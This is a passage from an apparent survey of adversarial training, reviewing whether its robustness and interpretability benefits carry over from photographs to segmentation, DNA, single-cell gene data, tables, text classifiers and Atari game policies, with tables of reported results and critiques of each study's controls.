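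A more recent method uses frequency to schedule training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, modified the training of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. For the first three quarters of training, the network saw images at half their usual width and height, and so without fine detail. It then trained on full-size images, with Gaussian noise added to a random square of each. To measure accuracy, they trained a linear classifier on the finished network's representation. These are some of the results on a 100-class version of ImageNet:

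| Images | DINOv2 | Coarse-to-fine only | Coarse-to-fine with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 29.6% | 57.5% |
| Contrast | 51.5% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Fog | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Pixelation | 51.8% | 50.5% | 49.2% |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 46.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |

On its own, the schedule of starting with coarse images made the network more robust to contrast changes and fog but less robust to noise, which suggests that it came to rely more on fine detail. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the late training on full-size images. As with fog noise, the frequencies in the training images poorly predicted the ones the network learned to rely on.

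Adding noise patches reversed the loss on noise and preserved most of the gains at low frequencies. However, the four kinds of noise in the benchmark account for about 85% of the total improvement. Accuracy on the other 15 corruptions rose by only about one point on average, and by less on fog. The advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained a larger network on all of ImageNet. Its average error on corrupted images was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary DINOv2, and its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower, although training took more than a third less time. They suggested combining the schedule with adversarial training but left this to future work.

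## Whether the benefits appear outside image classification

The min-max objective is not specific to images. An algorithm can attack any network whose loss has a gradient with respect to its input, and researchers have adversarially trained networks on DNA, gene activity, tabular data, text and video games. Whether the side benefits also appear depends on what these inputs have in common with photographs.

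### What the data need to share with images

Adversarial training makes gradients clearer only if the permitted changes preserve an input's meaning. An image of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel value has moved by 8/255, so a network that learns to ignore such changes loses only responses that people don't share. If some permitted changes alter the meaning, training teaches the network to ignore differences it should respond to.

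The frequency effect also requires the input to have a meaningful order. Swapping two columns of a table loses no information, but it changes each row's Fourier transform.

| Input | Small changes that keep the meaning | Natural ordering by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Small shifts in pixel values | Yes |
| Sound | Faint changes to the sound wave | Yes |
| Text | None that are reliably safe; networks can be attacked through their embeddings | Words have an order, but fine detail is essential |
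| DNA | None that are reliably safe; one letter can matter | Letters have an order, but fine detail is essential |
| Gene activity | Probably small shifts, but nobody can check by looking | No, the order of the genes is arbitrary |
| Tables | Depends on the column | No, the order of the columns is arbitrary |

A bias towards low frequencies would be of little use for text, even though one can compute a Fourier transform along a sentence or a stretch of DNA. Blurring a photograph usually leaves its objects recognisable, but averaging neighbouring words makes the text unreadable.

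### Segmentation networks

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph, so both conditions hold. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) compared four networks that label 21 classes, including the background. One was a ready-made standard network. Another took its main layers from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier and was then trained for segmentation in the ordinary way. Sandoval-Segura trained the other two adversarially, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and three attack steps.

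The table gives the share of correctly labelled pixels and the mean intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area.

| Network | Pixel accuracy, clean | Pixel accuracy, attacked | Mean IoU, clean | Mean IoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 50 layers | 91.4% | 20.5% | 60.5% | 2.0% |
| Robust main layers only, 50 layers | 82.1% | 68.4% | 19.0% | 7.9% |
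| Adversarially trained, 50 layers | 88.2% | 80.4% | 32.2% | 15.5% |
| Adversarially trained, 101 layers | 82.0% | 74.5% | 6.8% | 4.5% |

Pixel accuracy makes the robust networks look better than they are. If background covered 80% of the pixels, a network that labelled everything as background would have 80% pixel accuracy but a mean IoU across the 21 classes of only 80/21, or 3.8%. The 101-layer network is not far above that. Sandoval-Segura lacked the compute to finish training either adversarial network, and the 101-layer one had only three passes through the data.

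To examine the gradients, Sandoval-Segura blanked out a 100-by-100-pixel region in each of seven photographs and used PGD to fill it in. If *x* is the damaged photograph, *y* the true map of labels, and *m* a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the filled-in picture is

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; L(x', y) + \lambda\,\|(x - x')\odot(1-m)\|_2$$

One term of the loss rewards pixels that make the network produce the right labels, and the other discourages changes outside the region. The loss does not require the result to look natural. The standard network filled the gaps with fine, noisy patterns, while the two adversarially trained networks usually produced plausible colours and shapes, such as a rudder or extra windows on an aircraft. The network with robust main layers did better than the standard one but worse than the two adversarially trained ones.

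The adversarially trained networks also made obvious mistakes. The 50-layer network drew a convincing right headlight on a car but failed on the left one, and neither network could draw a face. When started from a uniform image, the 50-layer network filled the areas labelled "car" with a jumble of windows and wheels.

Sandoval-Segura expected training with a label for every pixel to produce better images than training with one label per photograph, but the images were less realistic than those Santurkar and colleagues obtained from a classifier. This may be because the training was short, or because a single label encourages a network to learn features of whole objects.

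The map of labels shows where an object belongs, but every network received the same map, so it can't explain the difference between the robust networks and the standard one. The evidence is otherwise much like the early evidence from classifiers. It consists of a few pictures judged by eye, nobody knew which features the networks should use, and the robust networks were far less accurate than the standard one.

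### DNA sequences with known motifs

Proteins that switch genes on and off bind to short recurring patterns in DNA called motifs. Biologists train networks to predict this activity from a sequence, then use attributions to find the letters that influenced the prediction. They can insert known motifs into artificial sequences and check whether the attributions recover them.

The workshop paper *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* (Koo, Qian and colleagues, 2019) compared networks of different depths. Deeper networks generalised better, but their attributions recovered the biological patterns less well, so one can't judge a network's attributions by its accuracy.

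Adversarial training significantly improved the attributions, but so did regularisation and adding random noise to the data. The gains were largest with small datasets, where chance correlations are more common. This fits the observation by Tsipras and colleagues that ordinary training picks up such correlations, and any method that suppresses them should help. This explanation does not depend on worst-case perturbations, whereas in the metamer and X-ray experiments random noise did not match adversarial training.

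Changing the architecture can also help. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) found that applying an exponential function to the first layer's outputs consistently produced interpretable and robust representations of motifs.

A later preprint co-written by Koo identifies a source of noise specific to categorical inputs. A DNA network receives four numbers for each position, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others, so the four numbers always add up to 1. During training the network never receives an input that breaks this rule, so its response to such inputs is arbitrary, which adds a random component to the gradient.

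This is the manifold account in a case where the surface is known exactly. A change keeps the sum at 1 only if its four entries add up to 0, so subtracting the average of the gradient's four entries removes the part that points off the surface. For example, a gradient of (0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) becomes (0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0). This correction requires no retraining, so a fair test of adversarial training on DNA should apply it to both the adversarially trained network and the standard one. Otherwise, some of the apparent benefit might come from reducing noise that the subtraction would have removed anyway.

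### Gene activity in single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in an individual cell. Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023), in *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, trained networks to recognise a cell's type from these measurements. They first simulated 2,700 cells of nine types, with 1,200 genes, including 65 key genes fixed in advance.

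Sadria and colleagues trained a standard network, attacked each cell once using that network's gradients, and trained again on the 2,700 original cells plus the 2,700 attacked ones. Unlike Mądry and colleagues, they did not update the attacks as the new network learned.

Gene activity has no established perturbation budget, so Sadria and colleagues looked for one that clearly reduced the network's accuracy without visibly disrupting a two-dimensional map of the cells. They chose values between 1 and 1.2 for the one-step attack. A budget of 3.2 broke up the groups on the map. Their measurements were centred and scaled, and if this gave each gene a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, the attacker could move every gene by more than it typically varies between cells. On CIFAR-10, by comparison, a budget of 8/255 is about an eighth of a pixel value's standard deviation. The map shows whether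 groups of cells stay together, but it can't confirm that each cell would still belong to the same type.

Accuracy under attack was as low as 30% with standard training and almost 100% with adversarial training. Such high accuracy under such large changes is a reason for caution, because the attack uses the correct label, so its changes can reveal that label to a network that has learned to recognise them.

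Sadria and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to the standard and retrained networks and counted how many of the key genes each method found. The methods were saliency maps, activation maximisation (which searches for the input that activates a unit most strongly), LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs) and three versions of SHAP (which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs). They also combined the methods by counting, for each gene, how many methods ranked it in their top 20. A random list of 20 genes would contain about one of the 65 key genes.

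The retrained network revealed more key genes for most cell types, and for almost all cell types when the six methods were combined. Poor accuracy in the standard network can't explain the difference, since it already classified 98.2% of the unaltered cells correctly. But the retrained network had twice as many training examples, half of them altered. Without a control trained on randomly altered cells, the benefit can't be attributed to the attacks. The DNA results make this control especially important.

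Sadria and colleagues also studied real cells from the hippocampus and pancreas of mice. These results show less about adversarial training because they include the genes found with the retrained network but not those found with a standard one. The researchers compared these genes with those found by differential expression analysis, a statistical test for genes whose activity differs between cell types. Half of the top 100 genes for astrocytes and about a third of those for endothelial cells appeared on both lists.

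For the hippocampus, they reported that 50 of the 59 top genes were known to matter in the relevant cell type or in neuron development generally, which is a lenient standard for brain tissue. They also wrote that only their method found 50 of the 59, but their table marks just 18 genes as missed by differential expression.

The simulated cells and artificial DNA nevertheless provide better evidence about interpretability than most of the work on photographs, because the researchers knew the right answers. Two separate groups found improvements, though they used different data and training procedures.

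### Tables

*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) used adversarial training to get clearer and more stable explanations, citing experiments on images and a theory for single-layer models. Senthilkumar's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (2024), tested whether the effect extends to tabular data.

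The thesis compares networks trained on MNIST and on California Housing, which describes districts by eight numbers such as income and location. For each dataset, Senthilkumar trained a standard network and three robust ones, with L-infinity budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. An algorithm then generated counterfactuals for another class, favouring inputs that the network treated as typical of that class, so the results should reflect what the network had learned.

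A plausible counterfactual resembles real members of its new class. Senthilkumar measured implausibility as the average distance from the counterfactual *x*′ to the set *X* of its 100 nearest neighbours in that class:

$$\text{implausibility}(x') = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\text{dist}(x',x)$$

For one set of counterfactuals, the search stopped as soon as the network gave the new class a probability above 50%. For the other, it continued until the gradient was nearly zero or it had taken 1,000 steps. Lower values are better. The two datasets use different distance measures, so their values aren't comparable.

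| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.2 | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.05 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, standard | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
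| Housing, ε = 0.05 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Housing, ε = 0.1 | 81.0% | 57.2% | 1.224 | 2.884 |
| Housing, ε = 0.3 | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On MNIST, robust training improved counterfactuals both at the decision boundary and beyond it, and accuracy on clean digits hardly changed at the two smaller perturbation budgets. On the housing data, it improved only the counterfactuals at the boundary. Beyond the boundary, all three robust networks produced less plausible counterfactuals than the standard network.

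Even the improvement at the boundary may be partly due to the larger change needed to make a robust network switch class. The search has to move further from the original class and may therefore end closer to the new one, even if the network has learned nothing more meaningful about houses.

Senthilkumar suggested that adversarial training had moved the region the network treats as typical of a class away from the real data, and cited the large loss of accuracy on the housing data as further evidence. But accuracy doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the network trained at 0.1 was more accurate than the one trained at 0.3 and still produced less plausible counterfactuals beyond the boundary.

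A more basic reason is that the perturbations may not preserve meaning. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a shift of 0.3 leaves the digit readable. In tabular housing data, a modest shift in longitude can move a district from the coast to a much cheaper area inland. Senthilkumar made the same general point and warned that distance between rows may be a poor measure of plausibility when the columns describe different things. The thesis used only one tabular dataset and very small networks (ten hidden units for the housing data), so it can show that the benefit isn't automatic, but not how often it fails.

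### Text classifiers

Researchers usually perturb the embeddings when they work with text, as in the GPT-2 Small experiment. Li, He and colleagues (2023) perturbed the embeddings of BERT, a language model that can be fine-tuned to classify text, in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*. Their method, REGEX, combines two procedures.

The robustness procedure includes a penalty on the loss gradient and virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small change δ to the embeddings that most alters the network's output:

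$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell\left(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\right)$$

One procedure compares the network's new output with its old one instead of with the correct label. The other, explanation-guided training, masks the words with the lowest attributions and trains the network's attention to match the attributions. This second procedure could improve explanations whether or not the network becomes more robust, so the two effects have to be separated.

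Li and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing words. Let *p*(all) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text, *p*(top) the probability with only the highest-ranked words, *p*(rest) the probability with those words removed, and *p*(none) the probability with no words. Apart from a rule that prevents negative drops, their measures amount to

$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{p(\text{top})-p(\text{none})}{p(\text{all})-p(\text{none})},\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{p(\text{all})-p(\text{rest})}{p(\text{all})-p(\text{none})}$$

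If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, both measures are 0.75. Li and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These are the scores on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, for two attribution methods. Scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients, and DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with a reference value.

| Training | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Sufficiency, DeepLIFT | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT |
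|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Explanation-guided only | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Robustness only | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Robustness training produced almost all of the improvement. Explanation-guided training alone barely changed sufficiency and reduced comprehensiveness, though it gave some further improvement when combined with robustness training. This experiment can't separate the effects of virtual adversarial training and the gradient penalty, because Li and colleagues added or removed the two together.

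REGEX and ordinary training were similarly accurate. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 89.7 and 90.1 on SST and differed by less than two points on the other five datasets. Explanations were also more stable with REGEX. When Li and colleagues trained four REGEX networks from different random starting points, the sets of words that any two networks ranked in the top quarter had an average overlap of 0.49 (shared words divided by all the words in either set), compared with 0.36 after ordinary training. Random choices would give an overlap of about 0.14.

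The results on Amazon reviews are weaker than the paper's claim of improvement in all settings suggests. For reviews of musical instruments, the comprehensiveness of the gradient multiplied by the input fell from 0.28 to 0.18 with adversarial training, hardly better than the 0.16 for randomly chosen words. Sufficiency rose, but it also rose for random words, from 0.16 to 0.52. A network that gives the same answer from any half of a review will score well on sufficiency whichever words an explanation selects, so part of that gain comes from the network's greater tolerance of missing words.

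This problem doesn't arise on SST, because the sufficiency of random words fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.30. The SST result is fairly good evidence that robustness makes explanations of text classifiers more faithful. However, it comes from removing words rather than from texts with deliberately planted deciding words. It also doesn't show that people find the explanations clearer. Li and colleagues gave only two examples of highlighted reviews and suggested a study with people as future work.

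### Game-playing policies and spatial frequency

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, and its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) studied policies for Atari games. The network receives images of the screen and estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. Because the inputs are images, spatial frequency has its usual meaning, but the task is to choose actions rather than classify images.

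Korkmaz compared ordinary policies with ones trained by a state-adversarial method that aims to make them robust to changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. For each policy, an attack searched for the smallest change within that limit that altered the preferred action. The attack succeeded even on the policies trained to be robust. Korkmaz then computed the Fourier transform of the changes the attack found and added up their energy at each frequency.

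In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the changes that fooled the robust policies had more of their energy at low frequencies, which matches what Yin and colleagues found for image classifiers. This finding is about the frequencies at which a policy is vulnerable, and it doesn't show that the policy would play better on a noisy screen or worse on a foggy one.

Korkmaz's later papers complicate this picture:

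- *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) reports that robust policies share the same highly sensitive directions with ordinary ones. If so, adversarial training hasn't removed the non-robust features that these directions reflect.
- *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that training against high-frequency corruptions makes policies more vulnerable to corruptions in another frequency band. This resembles the losses of robust classifiers on fog.
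- *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the sensitive directions of robust policies have a more evenly spread spectrum. An even spread is different from a concentration at low frequencies, although the method also differs, since it combines sensitive directions from many states.

All four papers come from the same researcher and use Atari games, so they don't amount to independent replication.

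The 2021 study of vulnerabilities also bears on interpretability, and here the results are unfavourable. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and measured how much value the policy would lose by following the action it then preferred. If $Z_{i,j}(s)$ is the screen without pixel (*i*, *j*) and *a*\* is the action originally preferred, the loss is

$$K(i,j) = Q(s,a^*) - Q\left(s,\ \arg\max_a Q(Z_{i,j}(s),a)\right)$$

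This is zero unless removing the pixel changes the action. Korkmaz measured how concentrated the resulting maps were by dividing their L1 norm by their L2 norm. The square of that ratio is the number of equally important pixels that would give the same result, out of 7,056 on the screen:

| Game | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
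| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The robust policies' sensitivity was much more concentrated, but not on the parts of the screen that matter in the game. In Freeway, the ordinary policy was sensitive in the area where the action takes place, while the robust policy's map showed a regular grid. In BankHeist, both policies were sensitive near the fuel gauge, which is relevant because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. In RoadRunner, even the ordinary policy was sensitive in an irrelevant area, one that the player can't reach.

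Korkmaz hypothesised that adversarial training separates a policy's vulnerabilities from the features relevant to good play. The maps are a clear example of sparse sensitivity that doesn't correspond to anything a person would consider important, though they are not input gradients, and removing a pixel differs from the changes used in training. The comparison also doesn't match the policies by game score, so some of the differences could come from how well they played.

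### Sound and other signals

Sound meets both conditions, and adversarial training makes speech metamers more recognisable. The natural test of the frequency effect would compare standard and robust speech networks on recordings with a low-pitched hum and recordings with a high-pitched hiss. None of the studies described here ran this test.

If the energy argument used for images also applies to speech, a robust network should rely less on consonants such as "s" and "f". These consonants depend on faint high-frequency noise, so an attacker with a fixed budget can erase them more easily than vowels, which have much of their energy at low frequencies. The network should therefore tolerate hiss better but confuse words like "sin" and "fin" more often. Since such consonants distinguish many words, it could lose more accuracy on clean speech than it gains on noisy speech.

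The prediction would differ for other signals, because it depends on which frequencies hold most of the signal's energy and whether these also carry the information needed for the task. In a heartbeat recording, for example, the sharp spike of each beat has plenty of energy at fairly high frequencies, so a robust network need not rely more on the low frequencies.

Object detection and segmentation use ordinary photographs, so the pattern found in classifiers is more likely to recur there. The gains Salman and colleagues found on both tasks were in ordinary accuracy, not resistance to corruption. Sandoval-Segura tested segmentation networks against attacks but not against noise, blur or fog. A test on these corruptions would need to score large and small objects separately, because a network that ignores fine detail could still find large objects in a noisy photograph but miss small ones.
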